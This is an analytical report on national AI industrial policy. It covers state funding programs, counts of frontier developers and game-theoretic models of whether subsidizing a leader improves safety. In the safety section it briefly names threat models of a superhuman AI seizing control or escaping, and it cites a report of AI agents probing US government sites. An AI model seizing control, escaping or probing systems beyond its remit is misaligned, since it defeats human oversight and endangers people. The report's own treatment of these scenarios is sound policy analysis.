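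The money also covers only a single budget year. A developer that catches up in 2028 will need customers to pay for its next model in 2029. Ko Byoung-chul, a professor at Keimyung University, told Kim that the government should be the first customer for Korean AI and should mostly avoid building public chatbots itself. The government has started doing this with a 250 billion won project to offer the whole population chatbots and agents based on Korean models. Officials expect the project to pay for about 2,000 rented B200 chips, enough for 10 million users a day. But free public chatbots could take users away from commercial Korean ones, which is part of Ko's objection to state-built services.

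### Gulf, Indian, Japanese and British programs

Other states have spent less on frontier training, or have spent their money on something else.

| Country | Public commitment | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | $300 million for the Falcon Foundation in 2024, plus much larger investments in data centers | Open models, briefly strong in 2023; sites for American firms |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain, a company of the state's Public Investment Fund | An Arabic model; data centers; $3 billion invested in xAI |
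| India | About $1.25 billion for the whole AI mission | A 105-billion-parameter model from Sarvam |
| Japan | About 1 trillion yen (over $6 billion) planned over five years | Respectable models, none near the frontier |
| United Kingdom | £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit | Support for start-ups, but no general frontier model |

The UAE came closest to matching the leading models early on. In September 2023, a government research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, trained on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ranked it first among them, with 68.7 points to 67.4 for Meta's Llama 2. It was still weaker than GPT-4, released six months earlier. The cost of keeping up then rose much faster than the institute's budget. K2 Think, a reasoning model that another Abu Dhabi institution released in 2025, was built on Alibaba's open Qwen model.

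Abu Dhabi's larger sums have gone to American companies. MGX, its technology fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under a preliminary agreement reported in May 2025, the UAE could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, but a fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American firms building data centers in the country. The UAE gains rent, influence and some computing power of its own, but not a frontier developer.

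Saudi Arabia has followed a similar path with Humain, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched on May 12, 2025, the day before Trump arrived in Riyadh. Humain offers an Arabic chatbot, but its main business is computing power. It agreed to build a 500-megawatt data center for xAI and became a shareholder in the company, which strengthens an incumbent foreign developer. The timing of the launch suggests that Saudi Arabia was acting more on opportunity than on fear, because Washington was about to make chips easier for the Gulf states to buy and Riyadh wanted an industry to replace oil.

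The timing of India's call for its own foundation models suggests that it was responding to DeepSeek, a Chinese firm. The government approved its AI mission in March 2024 and was already arranging access to chips, but it invited companies to propose Indian foundation models on January 30, 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek's success with few chips made the attempt look affordable. India may therefore have acted on good news about costs, whereas in the chain, states act because they expect a loss. The US had also announced limits on chip exports to India that month, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. The chips Sarvam received for its Indian model equaled about a quarter of one percent of what OpenAI had.

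Japan's plan to concentrate money on one effort, which became public in December 2025, and Britain's £500 million both came before Mythos and the American restrictions. Both governments said they wanted to depend less on foreign AI, but that concern is old and can't be tied to a single American measure. Britain has mostly avoided funding a national champion by backing start-ups in particular parts of the industry. It also has less need to build expertise from nothing because DeepMind is in London, although DeepMind's American ownership matters a great deal if the worry is access.

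Across the five countries, governments have responded with many programs, but none has produced a frontier developer, mostly because each program's budget is small compared with what a leading developer spends in a few months. Several programs have also increased demand for Nvidia's chips and given American developers new sites and capital.

### Pooling the money

Countries that can't afford to develop frontier AI alone might be able to do it together. Tan and colleagues proposed in August 2025 that Canada, Japan, South Korea, several European countries and others merge their existing efforts into a "Public AI Company." Each would contribute a national champion such as Mistral or a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN. The company would share the expensive first stage of training and sell through a single interface, while national branches would adapt the models to local languages and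 run them in local data centers. The proposal follows the example of Airbus, which European governments created when their separate aircraft makers were losing to American firms.

Under the plan, ten people would spend three months building a first product on existing open models, using about 100,000 chip-hours at a computing cost of $150,000. A $2 billion frontier model would come later, once there was demand. Starting small limits the loss if the idea is bad. However, the first product's success would show only that governments and customers like the service, and would provide almost no evidence about whether the partners could train a frontier model.

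In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in November 2025, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues describe a dilemma that frontier AI creates for mid-sized countries. If these countries adopt American or Chinese AI, a foreign state can take their data, degrade the service or cut it off. If they hold back, they grow weaker economically and militarily. Abecassis and colleagues argue that national champions don't solve this problem, because each country pays for its own copy of the same infrastructure and still ends up behind.

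| Projected cost | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The memo's cost projections, which extend past growth of 2.4-fold a year for training runs and 1.9-fold for clusters, already look much too low. OpenAI's Abilene site had cost $31.2 billion by November 2026, more than five times the memo's figure for that year. That cost includes buildings as well as hardware, though hardware is usually the larger part. The memo describes its own numbers as unreliable and cites Anthropic's chief executive, who expected training runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. If the projections were right, Korea could nearly manage alone, since 16 trillion won would pay for the leading cluster of 2027.

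The memo was also too optimistic about the available computing power. It counted on five European gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but the first will probably open in 2028, and the EU's tender lets it start much smaller. The partners would also still buy American chips, so the US government could slow a project mainly intended to make them independent of the United States.

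The argument about talent is weaker than it sounds. According to the memo, 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from or work in countries other than the US and China. That figure includes people born in Canada or India who have spent their careers in California. Some might return for a good salary and an inspiring project, but we can't infer much about how many would from where they were born.

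Politics may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Tan and colleagues cite the failed Swedish battery maker Northvolt and the European cloud project Gaia-X as warnings of what happens when political aims override commercial ones. They recommend avoiding permanent national quotas and agreeing on conditions for shutting the company down. Abecassis and colleagues want appointed leaders who can act without waiting for every member's consent. These rules are sensible, but governments paying billions would be tempted to break them.

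Whether countries gain frontier developers by pooling their funds depends on how much it costs to stay at the frontier. Suppose six countries can each spend $6 billion a year. If staying at the frontier costs $30 billion a year, none can support a frontier developer alone, but together they can support one. If it costs $5 billion, each could support its own, and pooling would leave them with one instead of six. Current spending by the leaders is far closer to the first case, so pooling would add a single frontier developer, while separate programs would add several weak developers or none.

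So far states have preferred to act separately. Korea has the largest new program of the possible members Tan and colleagues list. But it designed that program around Korean companies, and in October Ryu said the ministry had not seriously considered letting foreign investors in.

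## Counting frontier developers and tracing the effect of state support

No official cutoff separates frontier developers from the rest. Epoch AI keeps a financial database of companies near the frontier, but it has no formal criteria for choosing them and leaves out Alibaba for lack of data. Researchers and regulators use at least four definitions, which give different counts and different lists of companies.

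### Four definitions

A regulator can count every developer that has trained a model with more than a set amount of computation. This amount is measured in FLOP, the number of additions and multiplications in the training run, and the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵. For most language models, the total is about six times the number of weights times the number of tokens of training text. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the training run used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

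In mid-2025, Epoch AI found 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, from 12 developers. The developers included the oil company Saudi Aramco but not DeepSeek, whose models had used less than half that much computation. When a company published too little information, Epoch AI often estimated a model's training computation from its benchmark scores. In Epoch AI's tests of this method, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2.

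More developers also pass a fixed threshold every year. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about half the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It is now a fiftieth of the compute used for the largest known run, xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. A cutoff set relative to the largest run is stricter. At a tenth of Grok 4's compute, the mid-2025 list shrinks to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and Meta's qualifying model was still in training.

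Developers can be counted by capability without knowing how they trained their models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale and, according to Epoch AI, gives models higher scores if they do better on the harder tests. A developer counts as within six months of the frontier if its best model scores at least as high as the world's best model did six months earlier.

The OECD uses the price-quality frontier, which consists of the models that no cheaper model matches in quality. The broadest definition counts anyone who has developed a notable model. Epoch AI calls a model notable if it advanced the state of the art, was highly cited, had over a million monthly users, was historically significant or cost more than $1 million to develop. Switzerland's Apertus used roughly $15 million worth of computing, so its cost is enough to qualify it.

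The table applies all four definitions to mid-April 2026, the date of the OECD's latest figures. The compute row adds Alibaba to the mid-2025 list because Epoch AI estimates that training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max model took 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Definition | Developers | Who is in |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10²⁵ FLOP in training | At least 13 | Alibaba, Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai |
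| Within six months of the best model | 6 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai |
| On the price-quality frontier | 8 | Large technology companies and newer AI specialists, from the United States and China |
| Any notable model | Probably dozens | Most of the above, plus many others, such as India's Sarvam, the Swiss universities and the Korean contest teams |

Mistral counts as a frontier developer by compute but not by capability. Moonshot was outside both groups in April, but by September it had the third-best score of any developer. Capability cutoffs are also sensitive to small differences. With a three-month limit, only OpenAI would have qualified in April, because Anthropic fell 0.09 points short.

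### The OECD's count

The best-known series of developer counts comes from the OECD, a policy organization of mostly wealthy countries. Its *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the number of language-model developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and that the number on its price-quality frontier rose from 2 to 8 over three years.

The numbers come from an OECD database, described in *AIKoD data*, that combines list prices from the websites of 51 cloud providers with each model's public benchmark scores. The count includes a developer when a cloud provider sells access to that developer's model. The database omits models that companies keep private, and it may underrepresent China, where the OECD has trouble getting data.

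The database counts two models as separate if they differ in any of six characteristics, including size, version and the amount of text they can take in at once. The number of models on sale rose from 22 to 453 over the same period, but many of these are closely related. A company that adapts someone else's open model could also count as a developer, so the 47 developers probably include some that have never trained a large model from scratch.

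The OECD's starting count of nine is surprisingly low, since Epoch AI's capability table lists 16 organizations that released models in 2023, before the OECD's series starts. Many of those models were research releases that cloud providers may not have been selling. Some of the growth to 47 therefore reflects existing developers starting to sell access.

To compare prices, the OECD assumes that a typical user sends three tokens for every one the model writes. A model priced at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens has a combined price of 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10, or $4 per million tokens. The OECD also adjusts for models whose providers bill for reasoning the user never sees.

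An example with invented numbers shows how a weak model can be on the frontier when a stronger one is not.

| Model | Quality | Price per million tokens | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | $12 | Yes |
| B | 80 | $3 | Yes |
| C | 78 | $5 | No, because B is better and cheaper |
| D | 50 | $0.20 | Yes |

Model C is far more capable than D, but customers have no reason to buy it at that price. D is on the frontier because no better model is as cheap. A developer can therefore join the OECD's eight by making a small model that is very cheap to run, which takes much less money than training the most capable one. The rise from 2 to 8 helps customers, but it doesn't show that eight companies can compete on capability at the highest level.

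The OECD also finds that models usually stay on its frontier for only a few months, and takes this as a sign of strong competition. The lead in capability changes quickly too. GPT-4 held it for about a year, and Epoch AI finds that no later model has held it for much more than three months. But the thirteen models that have set a new record since September 2024 come from only three companies, with ten from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic.

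### Five near the top, three years running

The scores that Epoch AI had published by September 1, 2026, make it possible to count developers by capability in earlier years.

| Date | Within 6 months of the best | Within 9 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1, 2024 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| September 1, 2025 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| September 1, 2026 | 5 | 8 | 10 |

The number of developers within six months has stayed at five, while the OECD's broad count has multiplied. In 2024 the five were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. A year later xAI and Alibaba had replaced Meta and Mistral, and by September 2026 Moonshot had replaced xAI.

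The wider group doubled between 2024 and 2025. Much of the growth came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They raised the best scores so quickly that many developers could pass the previous year's record and still be far behind the new one. In September 2024, by contrast, the best score was less than four points higher than a year earlier, so the same companies met all three cutoffs.

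These counts are inexact. Grok 4.6, xAI's best model in September, missed the six-month cutoff by only 0.07 points. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for its score spans almost four points, or about three months of progress at the top score's recent rate of 14 points a year, so the count for 2026 could easily have been six. The table also omits models that Epoch AI hasn't scored, such as Korea's Motif 3.

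Chinese developers made up two of the five in September 2026 and four of the ten within a year of the best. No Chinese model has led the index since 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Mistral's best model scored slightly below one that OpenAI released in December 2024, putting the French company about 20 months behind.

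### How to attribute a developer to the state

Counting developers does not reveal why they exist. Crediting the state with one requires evidence of additionality.

The timing of state support can rule out some claims about its effect. State-linked money can't explain DeepSeek's R1, for example, because the money arrived more than a year after the model. Z.ai is a harder case, because state investment could have saved the company even though it came too late to explain how Z.ai reached the frontier. Its GLM-4 model had already passed 10²⁵ FLOP by January 2024, 14 months before three Chinese cities invested in the company.

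The state's share of a company's funding roughly indicates how much influence the state had. By this measure, the cities mattered far more to Z.ai than the EU did to Mistral. A small share can still be decisive if it comes when nobody else will invest, so Bpifrance's early investment in Mistral is harder to judge than its later, larger ones.

The best evidence would come from comparing supported companies with similar ones that the state turned down. Governments tend to choose companies that already look promising, so economists compare applicants just above and just below the cutoff. Korea's contest offers such a pair, since LG beat Motif by only 3.2 points in August 2026. If LG's models improve much faster than Motif's over the next two years, the free chips might be part of the reason. But a single pair is weak evidence, especially since LG is a conglomerate and Motif is a start-up.

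An analyst has to estimate how likely a company is to survive with and without state support. If the chance is 90 percent with support and 60 percent without it, the state has added 0.3 developers on average. The analyst then has to subtract any rivals that the support drove out, and researchers who study individual companies rarely look for those.

### Why survivors mislead

Suppose a state funds ten AI start-ups but not ten similar ones, and two survive in each group. Someone who studies only the four survivors will find that half of them had public money and may conclude that state support produced two developers. In fact, the support had no effect on survival, because the unfunded start-ups survived just as often.

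Of the 16 organizations that Epoch AI's table names for 2023, only seven had another model in the table from the year to September 2026: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. The other nine are 01.AI, Baichuan, Cerebras, Databricks, Microsoft, MosaicML, Salesforce, Stability AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which made Falcon. Few of these nine closed. Microsoft, for example, still trains models, and Databricks bought MosaicML in 2023.

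The Abu Dhabi institute is the only government body among the 16 and the clearest case of a state creating a developer that otherwise would not have existed. It couldn't keep up, so a list of today's leaders would leave out both the case and its outcome.

### Who paid for the current developers

The table lists, by score, the ten developers that were within 12 months of the best model in September 2026. The last column gives a judgment of whether each developer would have been in this group without state support (additionality).

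| Developer | Main funding | State support and timing | Additionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private investors, Amazon, Google | Defense contract in 2025, canceled in 2026 | Low |
| OpenAI | Private investors, Microsoft, SoftBank | Defense contract in 2025; help with the Ohio campus in 2026 | Low |
| Moonshot | Venture capital, Alibaba | No large early support on record | Low |
| Google | Its own profits | Defense contract in 2025 | Low |
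| Alibaba | Its own profits | "National team" status in 2017 | Low |
| xAI (now SpaceX) | Private investors | Defense contract in 2025; Gulf state funds among its investors | Low |
| DeepSeek | The hedge fund High-Flyer | State-linked investors from 2026 | Low |
| Meta | Its own profits | Tax breaks for data centers | Low |
| Z.ai | Private investors, later joined by state-owned ones | Investments by three cities in March 2025 | High for survival, on thin evidence |
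| Thinking Machines | Venture capital | None of any size known | Low |

Thinking Machines is the newest of the ten. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded it in 2025, and it joined the group within about 18 months with private funding.

The next table covers developers that are further behind, have changed course or have lost their independence.

| Developer | Main funding | State support and timing | What happened | Additionality |
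|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Private investors | Public shareholder since 2023; loan and purchases in 2025 and 2026 | Fell from the top five after 2024 | Unknown for 2023, low since |
| Motif | Private | Free chips from February to August 2026 | Eliminated from Korea's contest but still operating | High for its latest model, unknown for the company |
| MiniMax | Venture capital, then a stock listing | Unclear | Just outside the top ten | Unknown |
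| Technology Innovation Institute | Abu Dhabi's government | From the start | Briefly strong in 2023, then fell behind | High |
| Aleph Alpha | Mostly German companies | Mainly public customers | Gave up competing on general models in 2024 | Low |
| 01.AI | Venture capital, Alibaba | Unclear | Stopped training the largest models in early 2025 | Unknown |
| Inflection | Private investors, including Microsoft | None of any size known | Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024 | Low |

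The number of frontier developers fell when Inflection's researchers left for Microsoft, even though Inflection still exists as a company. The number stayed the same when SpaceX absorbed xAI, because the combined company kept training frontier models.

State money therefore plausibly accounts for at most one of the ten leading developers, Z.ai, and for none of the five within six months of the best. If Z.ai had a 50% chance of failing without the cities' support, that support added an expected half a developer. Public money seems to have mattered more among lower-ranked developers. Abu Dhabi created one, and chips provided by Korea probably helped a start-up build a much better model than it could have afforded on its own.

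These judgments cover only direct support for individual companies, not benefits that reach every developer in a country, such as public universities that train researchers. Foreign chatbots such as ChatGPT are not officially available in China, which leaves Chinese developers a huge home market without their strongest competitors. That protection may have helped Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot more than any grant or voucher, but comparing Chinese companies with one another couldn't show its effect, because they all benefit. The tables also can't show developers that never started because a favored rival had taken the researchers or the chips.

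### Other reasons the number rose

Private capital explains most of the top group. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* shows Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rising from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Private capital may explain less in China, where the six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The Chinese companies without a profitable parent depend more on outside investors, many of them state-affiliated.

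Partnerships with cloud companies let developers enter without building data centers. By the end of 2024, Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic, which rents a lot of computing power from Amazon. The arrangement resembles a computing voucher from a private company, except that Amazon gets shares and a large customer in return. Such partnerships can also reduce the number of developers if a cloud company hires its partner's staff, as Microsoft did with Inflection's.

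Open-weight release probably best explains the broad count. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, and find that open-source entrants drove much of the growth in the number of companies offering their own models. Open models cost about 90 percent less than comparable closed ones, which also makes them likely candidates for the cheap end of the OECD's frontier. The best open models trailed the leading closed ones in capability by an average of four months in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

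A developer can also catch up through *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 model, to improve much smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. Distillation lowers the cost of catching up but gives a company little help in taking the lead, because the new model learns from one that already exists. This could explain why Chinese developers have stayed within about a year of the frontier without ever leading, though a shortage of chips would explain it equally well.

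Kan and colleagues think American developers might stop selling outside access to their best models. That would help distinguish the two explanations, because developers that rely heavily on distillation should then fall further behind, while those held back mainly by chips should stay about as far behind as before.

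## Whether backing the leading developer makes AI development safer

State support has so far had little influence on which developer leads. A government could still strengthen the leader on purpose, in the hope that a company far ahead of its rivals will take more care. This argument for backing a champion has four premises:

1. State support widens the leader's lead.
2. A wider lead reduces the pressure to hurry.
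3. The leader uses the slack to make its models safer.
4. Its rivals do not become more dangerous in response.

A *safety margin* is a lead large enough that a developer can spend time or computing power on safety and stay ahead. A monitoring system that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 gives a rough idea of how large that lead must be. It increases the computing power needed for the work it covers by about 20 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. To use such a system without falling behind, a developer needs about 20 percent more computing power for that work than an equally efficient rival. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 43 percent more computing power than Anthropic but only 8 percent more than Google DeepMind.

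### Whether support widens a lead

Government support widens a lead only if it goes mainly to one developer and is large compared with what that developer already spends. American support has rarely met both conditions. The Pentagon offered four rival developers contracts with the same maximum value, and cheap Japanese financing for power plants in Ohio might save OpenAI less than 1 percent of its computing bill.

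It also matters whom the leader is ahead of. If a government moves chips from the second American developer to the first, the gap between the two grows, but the American lead over China grows only if the first developer gets more out of the chips than the second would have.

Speeding up the leader also brings dangerous capabilities closer. Suppose the leader would build a dangerous kind of model in 24 months and its rival in 30. Government support then cuts the leader's time to 20 months, so its lead grows from six months to ten. The leader would have to wait four months to get back to the original date. Those four months may be more useful than earlier ones, because researchers can study a system much closer to the dangerous one. But if the leader doesn't wait, everyone has four months less to prepare.

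### Leads and the number of competitors

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple reason to expect a longer lead to improve safety. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so cutting safety helps a team win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to one another.

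If all the teams know one another's capabilities and the best team leads the second by *Δ*, the second team must be less safe than the leader by *Δ* to overtake it. For the second team, winning that way is worth *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's safety, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore tries to overtake whenever *s* is above *Δ*/*e*, and the leader cuts its safety to that level to deter it. With *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 30 percent if its lead is 0.3 and 60 percent if its lead is 0.6.

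More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The table uses the model's formulas with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1. The percentages show the direction of the effect and are not forecasts.

| Teams | Disaster risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Disaster risk if everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 percent | 67 percent |
| 3 | 67 percent | 75 percent |
| 5 | 80 percent | 83 percent |

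When capabilities are public, extra teams raise the risk because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams make the race safer because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Giving every firm more resources has opposite effects depending on the number of firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, and Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This is an argument for helping a small group of firms, not necessarily a single champion.

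It is less clear how much a lead of realistic length would help. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it. With his numbers, a developer one year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third when all three are level. The leader still wants to hurry because it can easily lose. Under Gan's payoff formula, a year's lead takes only about a sixth off what the leader gains in the contest by arriving another month sooner. To provide a safety margin, a lead may therefore need to be much longer than the few months today's leaders usually have.

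Some competition also encourages safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a model in which competition leads firms that build on the same AI provider's technology to invest more in safety. The same competition lowers the profits that fund this investment. A champion would face less competition, so it would have more money for safety but less commercial reason to spend it.

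### A model of subsidized computing power

In these models, no government subsidizes a single firm. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study that policy directly. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. If it uses *Y* units for performance and *X* for safety, it produces

performance: *p* = *BY*ᵝ

safety: *s* = *AX*ᵅ / *p*ᶿ

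*B* measures how good the developer is at improving performance, and *A* measures how productive its safety work is. The exponents *β* and *α* set how quickly performance and safety grow with computing power. The safety figure *s* is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so the probability of avoiding one is *s*/(1 + *s*). If *s* = 4, that probability is 80 percent.

The exponent *θ* is the *safety-performance tradeoff*, which measures how much more safety work a system needs to stay equally safe as it becomes more capable. If *θ* is 0, a more capable system needs no extra safety work. If it is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety that a given amount of safety work achieves. It can also be negative, as it might be for self-driving cars, which people won't buy unless they are both capable and safe.

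A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. If two developers have performance of 3 and 1, they win 75 and 25 percent of the time, respectively. The winner earns 1 if there is no disaster, and the loser earns nothing. Each developer loses *d* if there is a disaster, and each also pays for its computing power.

Jensen and colleagues combine the developers' risks in two ways. In one version, any developer can cause a disaster, so the overall chance of safety is the product of the developers' individual chances of being safe. In the other, only the winner can cause one, so the overall chance is an average of those individual chances, weighted by each developer's chance of winning. The choice of version can change whether backing a champion makes AI development safer, as this illustration with invented numbers shows.

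| | Favored developer's safety | Rival's safety | Favored developer's chance of winning | Overall safety if either can cause a disaster | Overall safety if only the winner can |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 80 percent | 80 percent | 50 percent | 64 percent | 80 percent |
| Support, and the rival cuts corners | 95 percent | 60 percent | 80 percent | 57 percent | 88 percent |
| Support, and the rival stays as careful | 95 percent | 80 percent | 80 percent | 76 percent | 92 percent |

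If either developer can cause a disaster, backing the leader helps only if the rival's safety stays above about 67 percent. If only the winner can cause one, a careless rival matters much less because it usually loses.

Whether it is more realistic to count only the developer that wins the race or every developer depends on the danger. If the main threat is that the first vastly superhuman system seizes control, the winner matters most. But theft of a dangerous model, misuse or an escape can happen at any developer. The cyberattack on Hugging Face that led OpenAI to halt training in the summer of 2026, for example, didn't depend on anyone winning a race. For dangers that already exist, it makes more sense to count every developer.

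No simple formula gives the developers' choices in this model, so Jensen and colleagues found them by computer. Their program starts with a guess at each developer's spending, calculates each one's best response to the others, and repeats until it reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no developer wants to change its spending. They then checked each of their claims for many combinations of *A*, *B*, *θ* and the other parameters. The claims held in every combination they tried, but they have not been proved in general.

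### When a subsidy helps and when it backfires

If computing power becomes cheaper for everyone, developers buy more of it for both purposes. Multiplying *X* and *Y* by *k* multiplies the safety odds by *k* to the power *α* − *θβ*. Suppose *α* and *β* are both one half, and each developer starts at 80 percent safety and doubles its computing power while keeping the same split between the two purposes.

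| Safety-performance tradeoff *θ* | Safety after doubling |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85 percent |
| 1 | 80 percent |
| 2 | 74 percent |

For identical developers, a general subsidy therefore makes AI safer only if *θ* is below *α*/*β*. Above that level, taxing computing power would be safer than subsidizing it.

When a subsidy goes to only one of two identical developers, safety at first falls as that developer's price for computing power falls, unless the tradeoff is weak. Once the price is close enough to zero, safety rises again and approaches 100 percent. The rival can then barely compete, so the favored developer can win easily and spend its nearly free computing power on safety.

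This result is the best theoretical support for backing a champion, but it holds only if the help is enormous. Support worth 1 percent of a developer's computing bill leaves the price far above zero, and in this model modest help can do harm. The result also assumes that the size of the prize is fixed. Jensen and colleagues warn that it no longer strictly holds if developers value better AI for its own sake. They evidently do, since customers pay more for a more capable model even when its developer is already ahead.

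Jensen and colleagues compare a stronger developer with a weaker one that has half its *B*. The subsidy halves the price of computing power for the developer that receives it.

| Safety-performance tradeoff | Which policy is safest |
|---|---|
| Weak | It varies; if any developer can cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is safer than helping the stronger |
| Fairly strong | Subsidize only the stronger developer |
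| Very strong | Subsidize nobody |

When the tradeoff is weak, both developers are willing to invest in safety, and widening the gap between them pushes the weaker one to cut corners. Both are reluctant to invest when the tradeoff is stronger, and a bigger lead then lets the stronger developer be careful. The model therefore supports a moderate subsidy for the leader mainly when the tradeoff is in the middle range, and nobody knows whether that is the case for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which training models to be harmless scaled about as well with model size as training them to be helpful. That suggests a mild tradeoff for chatbots, but it is weak evidence about agents that can operate computers for days.

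A government might instead support the most careful developer. In the model, a careful developer believes that safety is hard to achieve (*A* is low). If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, the careful developer is the right one to support. If the two differ only somewhat, subsidizing the more careful one often reduces safety. Supporting the careful developer is also not always right when any developer can cause a disaster.

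When Jensen and colleagues instead defined carefulness by how much a developer would lose in a disaster, subsidizing the developer with less to lose was better under many conditions. The one with more to lose won't sacrifice much safety to compete anyway, so relieving competitive pressure on it changes less. A ministry that picks the company with the better safety reputation could therefore make things worse, even if the reputation is accurate.

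The number of developers is fixed in this model, so it leaves out two possible effects of a subsidy. A subsidy could drive a rival out, which would remove one source of risk, or lead a foreign government to fund another developer, which would add one. In the third row of the illustration, adding a developer with 80 percent safety would reduce overall safety from 76 to 61 percent if any single developer can cause a disaster. That is below the 64 percent for the two developers before the subsidy.

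### How leaders and followers behave

A leader might slow down out of self-interest. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate, and once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible. Both firms race when the danger is low. When it is high enough, the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can occur.

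The follower keeps racing while the leader pauses. This does no harm in the model, because only the more advanced firm creates risk, but it limits how long the pause can last. A larger lead would give the leader more time before its rival caught up. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, since a firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before the other responds. A government that backs a champion in secret would therefore make restraint harder to sustain too.

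In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Paired volunteers chose each round between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices increased a player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

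Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead. Players in general were also more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so. If companies behave the same way, widening the leader's lead would make the leader take fewer risks but its rivals take more.

The evidence is fragile. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after the hypotheses they had registered in advance failed. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one of their full analyses but not in another, and it did not appear among players who had just chosen unsafe development themselves. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI company's mistake could harm everyone.

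### One Western project or several

The extreme version of backing a champion is to merge all Western developers into one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, assesses this option for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

A single project would end the race between Western companies, but Hadshar and Davidson argue that teams inside it might still compete, and that regulation could slow a race between several companies. Separate companies also have reasons to examine one another's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

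The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western chips might lengthen the American lead and allow a pause later. But a single Western project might be slower because of bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas, and China might respond by merging its own developers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

A government that merges its developers to beat China may also find it politically difficult to pause, because a sponsor that values the lead itself will not want its champion to give up any of it by pausing. In September 2026, President Trump rejected "putting on brakes" and told reporters that "we're leading China by a lot, and we're going to keep it that way," according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

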